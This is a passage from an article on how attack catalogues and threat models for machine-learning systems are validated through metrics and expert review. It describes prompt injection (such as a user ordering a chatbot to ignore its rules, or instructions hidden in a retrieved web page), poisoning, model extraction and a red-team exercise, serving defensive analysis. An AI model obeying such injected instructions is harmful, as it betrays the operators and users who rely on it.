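# Validating threat models and attack taxonomies for machine-learning systems through expert review

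## Threat models, attack catalogues and what it means to validate them

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules a programmer wrote. This opens them to unusual attacks, such as tampering with the examples a model learns from or persuading a chatbot to ignore its instructions. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning, and the field has grown quickly. Apostol Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found more than 11,354 papers on the subject posted to one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

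No one defending a system can read eleven thousand papers, so defenders work from lists of known attacks. These lists largely determine what defenders test for and what they ignore, so their quality matters. The usual way to assess a list is expert review, which here means any procedure in which people with relevant knowledge judge the list, use it or add to it.

### From catalogue to threat model

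A threat model covers one system or one kind of harm. It sets out what the system's owner wants to protect, from whom, what the attacker can do, and how an attack could succeed. An attack catalogue is any organised list of attacks, whether a ranking, a matrix or a tree. If its makers sort the entries into classes by stated rules, it is also an attack taxonomy. Catalogues describe attacks in general. Threat modellers select the ones that matter for a particular system, and rarely include an attack that the catalogue lacks.

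*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a risk assessment that depends on an existing attack catalogue. Its threat model has three attackers: someone who can influence the software and model files that a project takes from outside, someone who can only send requests to the finished service, and an insider with authorised access to data. The attack techniques come from a frozen copy of MITRE ATLAS, a large public catalogue. An assessor scores the project's security controls from 0 to 3. A hand-made mapping links those controls to the countermeasures that ATLAS lists for each technique, and a program then computes how feasible each technique is, also from 0 to 3. Huang and colleagues proved several properties of the program, including that stronger controls never raise a technique's feasibility score. These proofs don't address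 gaps in the catalogue, and the program gives no score to a technique that MITRE had not listed when the copy was made.

### Six kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, for example by rewriting malware until a detector labels it harmless. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data a system learns from or, in a wider use of the term, with data it looks up while running. Prompt injection inserts text into a language model's input that the model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. Training-data extraction gets a model to reproduce parts of its training data, such as a private address. Model extraction uses a model's answers to build a copy of it. A resource-exhaustion attack makes a system use so much computing time or money that it becomes slow, expensive or unavailable.

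Real attackers combine these attacks. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a training company's guide, describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to find flaws) targeted an internal model that approved requests for cloud resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it handled wrongly, and used them to make the original approve requests it should have refused. The team used model extraction followed by evasion, and a catalogue's maintainers have to decide whether to list this as one attack or two.

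### Three catalogues in current use

The NIST taxonomy is closest to the research literature. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) arranges attacks in a hierarchy by learning method, by the stage of a system's life at which the attack happens, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its main division is between predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast, and generative AI, which produces text or images. It lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for both, and adds misuse for generative AI. The 2025 edition also has an index that gives every attack a code, such as NISTAML.018 for prompt injection.

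NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026. It concentrates on agents, which are systems that can take actions such as sending email or running code, and adds a separate index of attacks on them. The draft uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, for what the 2025 edition called "AI". NIST is taking comments until 18 December, so the 2025 edition is still the latest finished one.

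ATLAS, which the non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains, is a matrix. Each column is a tactic, meaning something an attacker wants to achieve at a given stage, such as a first foothold or the theft of data, and lists the techniques that serve that aim. MITRE took the layout and 14 of the 16 tactics from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The other two tactics are AI Model Access, which covers how an attacker gets to the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as building a copy of the model to practise on. The May 2026 release also includes 57 case studies that trace documented attacks through the matrix. Each technique has a label for the strength of the evidence behind it. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" to mean that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

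ATLAS changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), an October survey of prompt injection, cites release 2026.08, and newer releases have probably followed. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* counted 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques in August.

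The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is much shorter. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit known for a similar list about web applications; an LLM is a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. The current edition dates from August 2026 and is the third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the entries in rank order:

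1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

The Top 10 contains different kinds of entries. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a design weakness (the system has more power to act than its job requires), and misinformation is a bad outcome that needs no attacker. By the definitions above, the Top 10 is therefore a catalogue but hardly a taxonomy, which matters little for a list meant to set priorities.

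Damianakis and Psounis found that NIST, MITRE and OWASP each divide prompt injection on a different basis and share little beyond the distinction between instructions that a user types and instructions that arrive inside retrieved material. The OWASP GenAI Security Project now maintains a conversion table, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, which links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to the security controls in 25 outside frameworks. A team can use such a table to move from one scheme to another, but not to decide which scheme divides the attacks well.

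### Why there is no answer key

Developers can check a spam filter against messages that people have already labelled, but they have nothing comparable for an attack catalogue because nobody has a full list of possible attacks.

For prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis put a number on the difficulty. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of distinct texts 50 tokens long is 100,000 multiplied by itself 50 times:

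(10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰

No search can cover every possible wording of an attack, but attacks can be sorted by method instead. Damianakis and Psounis argue that successful injections follow a fairly small number of strategies, which they group under six mechanisms. They derived the six by reasoning about how a language model turns text into behaviour, then compared them with thousands of recorded attacks. Even so, they present the scheme's coverage as "a falsifiable hypothesis, not a closed guarantee". That seems right, because however many attacks fit a catalogue, a new one could still show that it is incomplete.

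Once defenders test against a published list, attackers also have a reason to try something that is not on it. Damianakis and Psounis compared standard test sets with the entries to LLMail-Inject, a public competition whose participants could adjust their attacks as they went, and found that participants favoured the mechanisms that the test sets cover thinly. Past attacks are therefore not representative of future ones, and a catalogue that covers every recorded attack may still cover next year's attacks poorly.

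The systems themselves also change. In September 2025 ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, 112 entries in all. By August 2026, going by Expel's figures, the total had risen 59% to 178. It is hard to say how much of this growth reflects new attacks. Cunningham and Dotter attribute more than 45 of the additions to a joint project with companies, and name agents and language models as a main area of expansion, which points to new kinds of system. But some of the additions may be old attacks that MITRE had not yet described. Either way, an expert who approved ATLAS in autumn 2025 approved a considerably smaller catalogue than the one defenders use now.

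### Four questions in one phrase

Makers of catalogues tend to mention their experts briefly. NIST's bulletin on the new draft refers to a literature review, "conversations with experts" and the agency's own research. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with contributions to its list. These statements show that experts took part, but not what they judged. "Validated by experts" can answer at least four questions, and a good answer to one is little help in answering the others.

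A catalogue's completeness is the share of relevant attacks that have a place in it. Only relevant attacks count, so a catalogue for chatbots need not cover attacks on self-driving cars.

A taxonomy's classes are not distinct if one attack fits two or more of them equally well, a condition known as overlap. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) criticise the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy for this. That edition gives model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, three separate codes, depending on the type of system and the attacker's goal. Kiribuchi and colleagues also argue that two entries, indirect prompt injection and misaligned outputs, describe identical attacks in terms of different objectives.

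Validating a taxonomy also means checking whether people other than its makers can apply it. They may be unable to even when its classes are distinct. For example, a taxonomy might sort attacks by the attacker's goal, with classes that are perfectly separate on paper. A reviewer who has only a log of the attack cannot see that goal, and two reviewers will guess differently.

A catalogue helps if people who use it write better threat models, or find and fix more weaknesses, than they would have without it. Adoption is weak evidence of this. Real Python notes that security teams use the OWASP list as a checklist for threat modelling, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project reports more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition in the first 48 hours. Those facts show demand, but a team can work through a checklist carefully and still overlook the attack it later suffers.

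A catalogue can have some of these four properties without the others. One with a single class, called "attacks", would be complete and free of overlap, and any two reviewers would agree on every label, but it would be worthless. The OWASP list has overlapping classes, since a corrupted dataset from an outside supplier could go under either supply chain or data and model poisoning, but a developer may still learn a good deal from reading it.

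### A chatbot and ten attacks

In an invented example, a company puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers. The company downloaded the language model from a public repository, trained it further on old support conversations, and lets it retrieve web pages while it composes an answer. The security team adopts a catalogue whose classes are the six kinds of attack defined above. To check the catalogue, the team lists ten attacks that it considers relevant. A collection of attacks or incidents used to check a catalogue is called a reference set.

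| No. | Test attack | Classes that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user orders the chatbot to ignore the company's rules and promise a refund | Prompt injection |
| 2 | A user pastes in text that imitates a message from the company, and the chatbot grants a discount | Prompt injection |
| 3 | A user types the opening of an old support conversation, and the model completes it with a customer's phone number | Training-data extraction |
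| 4 | A user asks for sample complaint letters until one contains a real customer's address | Training-data extraction |
| 5 | Someone files fake support requests, which the company later uses for training | Data poisoning |
| 6 | A competitor collects answers at a slow pace over months and trains a copy of the model on them | Model extraction |
| 7 | A user sends requests that produce enormously long answers and run up the computing bill | Resource exhaustion |
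| 8 | Someone plants hidden instructions in a web page that the chatbot retrieves | Data poisoning; prompt injection |
| 9 | A competitor copies the model with a flood of queries that also brings the service down | Model extraction; resource exhaustion |
| 10 | The model file from the public repository contains code that runs when the company loads it | None |

Seven attacks fit one class each. Attack 8 fits two, because the attacker both corrupts data the system relies on and gives the model an instruction to obey. The published catalogues contain the same ambiguity. ATLAS has a technique called RAG Poisoning, where RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) means having a model look up documents before it answers. Kiribuchi and colleagues put that technique under prompt injection, despite its name, when they matched ATLAS to their own scheme. Attack 9 also fits two classes, because one flood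 of queries does two kinds of damage.

The malicious file, attack 10, fits none of the six classes. Kiribuchi and colleagues found a similar gap in a real taxonomy. Their class for code injection has a counterpart in ATLAS, named Unsafe ML Artifacts, but they found none in NIST's 2025 edition. If the company's team writes its threat model by going through the six classes in turn, it will consider people who type into the chat window, people who publish web pages and people who send in support requests, but nothing will prompt it to consider whoever uploaded the model.

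None of the ten attacks in the team's reference set is an evasion attack. The team can classify all of them without deciding what counts as evasion, so the exercise provides no evidence on whether that class is well defined or whether it is needed for a chatbot.

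## Criteria for a good catalogue and how to calculate them

The best-known criteria for judging a taxonomy come from information systems research, which studies how organisations use computers. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, surveyed 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies in that and related fields. They classed 24 of the taxonomies as intuitive, meaning that they were based on whatever grouping made sense to their creators, and 30 papers did not identify their method. To replace this practice, they wrote a step-by-step method that ends when the taxonomy meets their criteria.

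### When to stop building

Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions. Each dimension has at least two possible values, and every object has exactly one value on each dimension:

T = {Dᵢ (i = 1, …, n) | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ (j = 1, …, kᵢ); kᵢ ≥ 2}}

Here n is the number of dimensions, Dᵢ is one of them, and Cᵢⱼ is one of its kᵢ values. The catalogue in the chatbot example has one dimension, the kind of attack, whose values are the six classes. It doesn't meet the definition because attacks 8 and 9 each fit two classes and attack 10 fits none.

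Makers of a taxonomy work in rounds. In each round they either group some new objects, or think up distinctions and look for objects that show them, and then revise the taxonomy. They may stop once eight objective conditions hold:

1. They have examined all the objects, or a representative sample.
2. They merged or split no object in the last round.
3. Every class contains at least one object.
4. They added no dimension or class in the last round.
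5. They merged or split no dimension or class in the last round.
6. No dimension repeats another.
7. No class repeats another in the same dimension.
8. No combination of classes occurs twice.

The conditions about the last round test whether the taxonomy has stopped changing. It may have stopped because it is good, or only because its makers have stopped looking at new attacks. A catalogue that grows as fast as ATLAS might never meet these conditions. The condition about a representative sample is even harder to meet for attacks, since nobody has a full list to sample from.

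Nickerson and colleagues also list five subjective conditions that they consider necessary for a useful taxonomy. A taxonomy is concise if people can keep its dimensions and classes in mind, and Nickerson and colleagues suggest five to nine dimensions as a rough limit. It is robust if its classes separate the objects clearly enough to be of interest. It is comprehensive if it has a place for every known object, and extendible if it has room for new dimensions and classes when new kinds of object appear. It is explanatory if an object's place in it tells people something about the object. For instance, a defender who learns that an attack is model extraction can infer that the attacker needs many answers from the model and that a limit on queries might help.

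Nickerson and colleagues don't claim that the five conditions are sufficient. The only sufficient condition they could offer was that a taxonomy is useful if others use it, which they admitted is a tautology.

### What researchers do in practice

In a review of how researchers evaluate their taxonomies, *Criteria as a Prelude for Guiding Taxonomy Evaluation*, Szopinski, Schoormann and Kundisch (2020) found 201 papers that built a taxonomy but only 63 that evaluated one. Fifty-four papers stated their criteria, using 43 different ones in total, about half of which appeared in only one paper each. The most common was usefulness, which 34 papers used, but half of those did not say for whom or for what. Of 38 papers that followed Nickerson's method, 16 said only that they had applied the objective conditions.

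In *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021) reviewed how people had used the 2013 method, which Muntermann co-wrote. They found an evaluation of the taxonomy in 34% of 164 papers. Of the evaluation methods, 58% were illustrations with real objects, such as sorting a few of them into the finished taxonomy, and 9% were interviews with experts.

The criteria were often vague. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen (2023), in *A compendium and evaluation of taxonomy quality attributes*, checked the papers behind the 43 criteria and found that 17 of the criteria had no definition. Some papers defined a useful taxonomy as one that people use. Others used completeness, exhaustiveness, inclusiveness and comprehensiveness to mean roughly the same thing. In *Towards an Improved Taxonomy of Attacks related to Digital Identities* (2024), however, "comprehensiveness" means that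 experts can understand the taxonomy.

Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen narrowed the criteria to seven: Nickerson's five, plus mutual exclusiveness (no object fits two classes of the same dimension) and reliability (different people classify the same object the same way). They dropped usefulness and applicability, calling them placeholders for the other seven. For attack catalogues, dropping usefulness goes too far, because it is a separate criterion from the other seven.

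### Four fractions

Kaplan, Kühn and colleagues (2022) quantified several of these qualities in *Introducing an Evaluation Method for Taxonomies*. They adopted four metrics from earlier work that compared conceptual models with software tools. The metrics require a set of objects and a list of relevant terms for each one. In their running example, a taxonomy of mugs, a portable cup is an object, "closable lid" is one of its terms, and "ceramic" is a class.

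For the example from the previous section, take the chatbot as the only object and the ten attacks as its terms. The metrics then reduce to simple counts:

| Metric | What it counts | Chatbot catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Attacks that fit at least one class, out of all attacks | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| Soundness | Classes with at least one attack, out of all classes | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| Laconicity | Attacks that fit at most one class, out of all attacks | 8/10 = 0.80 |
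| Lucidity | Classes with at most one attack, out of all classes | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |

The general formulas allow for several objects. Write C for the set of classes, c for one class, R for one object and r for one of its terms:

completeness = Σ_R Σ_r complete(r) / Σ_R |R|

soundness = Σ_c max_R sound(c, R) / |C|

laconicity = Σ_R Σ_r laconic(r) / Σ_R |R|

lucidity = Σ_c min_R lucid(c, R) / |C|

Each function on the right equals 1 if the condition in the table holds and 0 if it doesn't. Because soundness uses the maximum, a class is sound if any object has a term that fits it. Lucidity uses the minimum, so a class is lucid only if no object has two terms that fit it.

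**Completeness.** The catalogue covers nine of the ten attacks that the team thought of, missing only attack 10, the malicious model file. Because the score is based only on those ten, it is weak evidence of the share of all relevant attacks that the catalogue covers. Estimating unseen attacks requires other methods.

**Soundness.** The class without an attack is evasion. Kaplan and colleagues say a low score may mean that the taxonomy has unnecessary classes or that the objects are not diverse enough. The team can't tell which from the score alone, so someone who knows chatbots has to decide whether, say, a user could misspell abuse to get it past the company's filter. If so, the team should add that attack to its reference set and keep the class.

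**Laconicity.** The two failures are attacks 8 and 9. Attack 10 passes, because an attack that fits no class does fit "at most one". By the same logic, a catalogue with no place for any of the ten attacks would have a perfect laconicity of 1. The score therefore means little without completeness beside it. Together the two give the share of attacks that fit exactly one class, which is what Nickerson's definition requires:

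completeness + laconicity − 1 = 0.90 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.70

These are attacks 1 to 7. Makers can also raise laconicity by requiring that each attack be assigned to only one class. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on AI agents, does this with its eight classes, although the underlying mechanisms may overlap.

**Lucidity.** Five of the six classes contain two or three attacks each, so all five fail. The sixth, evasion, passes only because it is empty. Any class that groups similar attacks fails as soon as the reference set contains two of them, so lucidity tends to fall as the reference set grows. Kaplan and colleagues take a low score to mean that the classes are too coarse and need splitting. That can be sensible for mugs, because "made from PET" and "contains polystyrene" both come under plastic and a buyer might care which it is. It makes much less sense for individual attacks,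 since people build a catalogue to group them.

Lucidity also depends on what counts as one object. If the team treats each attack as a separate object with a single term, no class can have two terms from the same object, and lucidity rises from 1/6 to 6/6. The catalogue and the attacks are the same, and the other three scores don't change. Anyone who reports lucidity therefore needs to say what the objects were.

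Lucidity works better when the terms are categories. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language* (2025) compares a new taxonomy with the labels in existing datasets, treating each dataset as an object and its labels as the terms. Laconicity was 1, but lucidity was 0.85 because several labels sometimes fell into one class. A security team could do the same with NIST's 2025 taxonomy as the object and its attack codes as the terms. A class for model poisoning would match three codes and so fail to be lucid. That result would be useful because it shows where one scheme divides attacks more finely than the other.

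### The orthogonality matrix

To check for overlap between classes, Kaplan and colleagues recommend an orthogonality matrix, a square table with the same classes along its rows and columns. The taxonomy's maker writes a 1 in a cell if belonging to the row's class implies belonging to the column's class, and a 0 otherwise. Fewer 1s mean more independent classes. In the mug taxonomy, an espresso mug is always small and a small mug is always for espresso, which gives two 1s. Tea gets a 1 under both medium and large, which is a slightly loose use of the rule because tea implies neither size on its own.

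Makers can fill in the cells by judgement or compute them from objects they have already classified. Computed from the ten chatbot attacks, the matrix has no 1s among the five classes that contain attacks. Attack 8 belongs to both data poisoning and prompt injection, but attack 5 is only data poisoning and attacks 1 and 2 are only prompt injection, so neither class implies the other. Model extraction and resource exhaustion also overlap without either implying the other. The matrix detects overlap only when every attack in one class also belongs to another. All the overlap in this catalogue is partial, so laconicity is the better test for it.

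### How the criteria conflict

A maker who wants good scores can get them by changing the classes instead of improving the catalogue. Here are the four metrics for the original catalogue and three alternatives, all with the same ten attacks:

| Catalogue | Completeness | Soundness | Laconicity | Lucidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six original classes | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| The six classes plus "other" | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
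| One class, "attacks" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ten classes, one for each attack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The catalogue with a class for each attack is perfect on all four metrics, but it only repeats the reference set, and an eleventh attack would probably not fit any of its classes. The catalogue with one class is perfect on three. Only its lucidity of 0 indicates a problem, which is a decent argument for keeping that metric despite its faults.

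A class for "other" attacks gives a defender no hint of what to look for, but adding one is more tempting because real catalogues have them. The class covers attack 10, and completeness stays at 1 even if someone thinks of new attacks later. Soundness and lucidity also rise in this example.

Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen found a way to detect such classes. Their program, trained on Wikipedia, estimates how similar two entries are in meaning. For each group of entries, it finds the two members that are least alike and counts the entries outside the group that are more similar to a member than those two are to each other. A coherent group has few such outside entries. In an American classification of industries, the group for electric power generation had none, while "Other Personal Services", which includes pet care, photofinishing and car parks, had 1,335.

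Splitting classes is often reasonable. The chatbot team could divide prompt injection into instructions that a user types and instructions that someone hides in a web page. This would make the catalogue more precise and point defenders to two different places, but it would also make the catalogue harder to use, because people would have one more definition to learn and one more boundary to apply. *OpenSCV* (2023), a taxonomy of flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), warns that too much detail can make a taxonomy harder to understand and less helpful.

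Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen use a formula that puts a number on part of this cost. It adds up 1/d for every heading and class, where d is the entry's depth in the tree:

conciseness = 1 / (1 + ln(Σ 1/d − 1))

With six classes at depth 2 under one heading at depth 1, the sum is 1 + 6/2 = 4, and conciseness is 1 / (1 + ln 3) ≈ 0.48. With ten classes, conciseness falls to about 0.38. Other measures improve as classes are added. Kaplan and colleagues consider a taxonomy more significant if it sorts the same objects into more distinct groups than its predecessors did, so splitting classes can increase significance while reducing conciseness.

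The conflict isn't inevitable. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen's comparison of taxonomies included two for the construction industry, Omniclass and Uniclass. Omniclass has more than twice as many categories, yet both scored 0.11 for conciseness, and Omniclass had the more coherent groups. Where a conflict does arise, the choice has to depend on the intended use. A program that sorts incident reports can handle hundreds of classes, but a developer working through a checklist before a release probably can't.

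### Which criteria need experts

A program can assess a few criteria from the catalogue's text alone, without a reference set. For example, it can compute conciseness and look for intruders. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) focuses on such measures and adds a check that every entry is an example of its heading. Bread filed under beverages would fail this check.

Kaplan's four fractions require a reference set of attacks and someone to assign each attack to its classes. The arithmetic is then mechanical, but assigning the attacks can take expertise. Attack 8, for example, counts as both prompt injection and data poisoning under the wider definition of data poisoning, but only as prompt injection under the narrow one. Using the narrow definition raises laconicity from 0.80 to 0.90 and lucidity from 1/6 to 2/6. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen label a count of unclassified objects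 as subjective because the result depends on how well the person counting can apply the taxonomy.

Measuring reliability requires at least two people to classify the same attacks independently. A statistic such as Cohen's kappa then measures their agreement beyond chance. Measuring correctness also requires answers agreed by experts, against which to compare the classifications, and measuring ease of use requires people to try the catalogue and fill in a questionnaire. All of this takes time and specialist knowledge. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen lacked both when they compared six taxonomies, so they skipped every measure that involved applying the taxonomies and could not assess reliability.

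Experts are hardest to replace on questions of relevance. They have to judge whether a class matters for the system at hand, whether it explains anything, and whether the reference set is varied enough for the fractions to mean much. They are less necessary where a team can count instead. *LLMTaxo* (2025), on taxonomies of claims from social media, keeps Kaplan's completeness and orthogonality but replaces the calculations with ratings by people and by the language model GPT-4. Ratings are quicker, but with an average rating, a team can't tell which attack fits no class, as it can when it calculates a completeness of 9/10.

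### Marking one's own work

Makers can apply nearly all of these criteria to their own catalogues, and many do. For example, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, classifies people who might misuse freely downloadable AI models for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The taxonomy has six attributes, such as money, prior knowledge and time, with 29 tiers in all. Zhang checked it against each of Nickerson's conditions and judged that it met all eight objective and all five subjective ones.

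Some of those judgements are generous. Nickerson's method requires at least one object in every class, and Zhang accepts a "plausible" type of attacker as enough, though many of the tiers rest on real cases, such as the cost of actual terrorist plots. For the condition about a representative sample, Zhang cites a "full review" of the literature on such threats but calls it a "targeted review" elsewhere in the same section. As evidence that the taxonomy is comprehensive, Zhang notes that the lowest and highest tiers have no outer limit. This guarantees a tier for any budget or length of planning, much as a class for "other" would, but it doesn't show that the six attributes are the right ones.

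Zhang also states that the tiers within each attribute don't overlap. But the lowest tier of organisational capacity covers one person or a cluster of two to four, and the next covers roughly four to twelve, so a group of four fits both by size. The higher tier also involves informal leadership, which may be enough to decide between them, but two analysts with a thin intelligence report could easily choose differently. An outsider trying to place a few real groups would likely notice the overlap quickly, but an author would find it much harder to see because they already know which tier they mean.

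Kaplan and colleagues demonstrated their method on a taxonomy of uncertainties in software design from the master's thesis of Niko Benkler, one of the paper's authors. Benkler scored the taxonomy at 1.0 for laconicity and lucidity and 0.97 for completeness and soundness. They did not build an orthogonality matrix or run a user study, and they state that they therefore cannot draw conclusions about reliability, correctness or ease of use.

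In fairness to Zhang, Nickerson and colleagues wrote their conditions for makers to apply to their own work. Makers can use them to decide when to stop building, and those who take them seriously will catch many faults. But it is a mistake to offer them as proof of a finished taxonomy's quality. Kundisch and colleagues treat evaluation as a separate stage after building. Szopinski and colleagues suggest involving researchers who did not work on the taxonomy and asking its intended users to classify objects themselves.

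Outside review can also miss flaws in a taxonomy. Companies and universities reviewed the first draft of the European Cybersecurity Taxonomy, one of the six that Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen compared. The taxonomy scored 0.31 for robustness on their scale, where 1 means no intruders. Three researchers built a rival taxonomy with the help of text-analysis software. It had no record of outside review, but scored 0.57. One dimension of the European taxonomy lists artificial intelligence, blockchain and disaster resilience as if they were alternatives. A reviewer asked only for general comments on a draft can overlook this, but would probably notice it if asked to classify a project that uses AI to plan for floods.

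## Choosing the reviewers and setting their tasks

Makers of a catalogue have four main ways to get outside opinions. They can consult experts in private, publish a draft for anyone to comment on, survey a panel once, or run a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, anonymous experts answer a survey over several rounds, see the group's answers after each round and may revise their own. The four forms are good at finding different faults:

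| Form of review | Faults it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private consultation | Unclear definitions; gaps that come up in conversation | How many experts share an opinion |
| Public comment | Gaps known to people the makers have never met | Whether readers who stayed silent approve |
| One-off panel or survey | Classes that reviewers confuse; qualities that many rate poorly | Whether a disagreement would survive discussion |
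| Delphi study | Disagreements that persist after people have read each other's reasons | Whether people who changed their minds had good reason to |

### Consultation and public comment

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, describe private consultation in unusual detail. They were ranking areas of research on AI reliability and security rather than attacks, but they also needed a list that specialists would recognise. Late in 2024 they spoke one-on-one with about 15 specialists, who suggested areas to add, drop or reword. In a conversation, researchers can ask what a suggestion means, and an expert can explain why two entries seem to be the same. But the researchers also decide which suggestions to accept, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that their own judgement may have biased the list. Readers also can't tell how many specialists asked for each change.

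NIST chose experts to consult privately on the November 2026 draft of its taxonomy. It is now inviting public comments from people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern machine-learning systems, who can email them until 18 December. The draft's five authors, Vassilev and colleagues, work at NIST, Northeastern University, the AI company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute.

NIST published a draft of *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) in October 2019 and took public comments until the end of January 2020. It replaced that draft with a new one in March 2023 (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023) and took comments for almost seven months, compared with less than six weeks for the current draft. Oprea and Vassilev also asked readers specific questions, such as what the latest attacks on AI models were and whether any new terms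 needed standardising. A question about new attacks is more likely to reveal a gap than a general request for feedback, because it prompts readers to look for attacks that the draft leaves out.

Public comment is the best of the four forms for reaching people the makers would never think to ask. A single email can establish a gap if it describes a missing attack in enough detail. But nobody knows how many people read the draft, so the comments can't serve as a measurement. If no one objects to a class, readers may think it is fine or may have stopped reading before they reached it. Commenters are also self-selected, and they tend to have spare time or something at stake.

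### Surveying a panel once

Researchers who recruit a panel know how many people they asked, so they can report proportions and averages. *EvoRiskBench* (2026), a test of security risks in AI agents, has a taxonomy that classifies risks by how they get into the agent and what effect they have. *EvoRiskBench* recruited 20 volunteers with backgrounds in fields such as AI security, red teaming and agent development to review it. On a scale of 1 to 5, the volunteers gave the classes of entry points an average of 4.24 for clarity but 3.91 for distinctiveness. They apparently understood each class but were less sure where one stopped and the next began.

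All 20 volunteers also agreed that the entry points had good coverage. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it means only that none of them, with the taxonomy in front of them, thought of a gap serious enough to withhold agreement.

Even a fairly large panel can include only a few people qualified to answer a given question. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to their survey and 53 took part, each rating only areas within their expertise. The survey covered 105 areas, so there were few ratings per area. The top-ranked area's perfect 5 for importance came from three people. O'Brien and colleagues left out any area with two or fewer ratings and invited another 45 specialists in the categories that were short of answers. Makers of attack catalogues could do the same, since a panel of 50 security experts might include only two or three who know much about model extraction.

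### Who should be on the panel

At least four kinds of experience are useful for reviewing an attack catalogue. Machine-learning researchers know the attacks in the literature, including those that have worked only in a laboratory. Security practitioners know how attackers get into ordinary computer systems. In the chatbot example, they would be most likely to notice the missing class for a malicious model file, since files that run hidden code when opened are an old problem. System owners know what the chatbot can do, such as whether it can issue a refund or only promise one. Incident responders, who investigate attacks after the event, know what evidence an attack leaves behind, so they can warn the makers if a class depends on something logs don't record, such as the attacker's goal.

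If non-specialists will use the catalogue, some of them should review it too. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of the risks of AI agents at work, recruited 26 people from software engineering, data science, design, healthcare and finance. Such a panel probably can't judge whether a list of risks is complete, but it can show whether a nurse or an accountant could use it.

Finding reviewers is difficult because there is no register of experts on attacks against machine learning. Many researchers use snowball sampling, in which they invite an initial group and ask its members to pass the invitation on. This takes little effort and reaches people who have never published anything. However, people mostly pass invitations to colleagues who do similar work, and the researchers can't calculate a response rate because they don't know how many people were invited.

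For a recent Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts through a database of invitees, nominations by participants (snowball sampling), a public form and professional networks. They could track the first two routes, through which they invited 826 people and 163 took part. The remaining 109 presumably came through the form and the networks. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried about them than other experts are.

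Experts can also have an interest in the result. A researcher who discovered an attack gains recognition if the attack gets its own entry. A company that sells a defence benefits if the corresponding attack ranks high, and a company that builds models might prefer a scheme that places responsibility on the user. O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited researchers whose papers they had cited as examples of each research area. These researchers know their areas well, but they have spent years on them and are unlikely to call them unimportant.

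Excluding everyone with a competing interest would leave few experts, so disclosing those interests and limiting their influence is more practical. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, a core team of five who declared no competing interests designed the survey, and the panel answered anonymously. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, and at least nine panellists worked for companies that develop the most advanced AI. The paper has 188 authors, many of them panellists. Authorship gave panellists a reason to finish the survey but may also have made them more willing to endorse the outcome. The makers of an attack catalogue could also ask reviewers not to rate entries that cite their own work.

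### How many reviewers are enough

Suppose that a catalogue has a gap and each reviewer would notice it with probability p. If the reviewers notice things independently of each other, the chance that at least one of n reviewers notices it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all of them miss it. The table shows the result for gaps that are fairly obvious, hard to see and very hard to see:

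| Chance that one reviewer notices | 8 reviewers | 17 reviewers | 50 reviewers |
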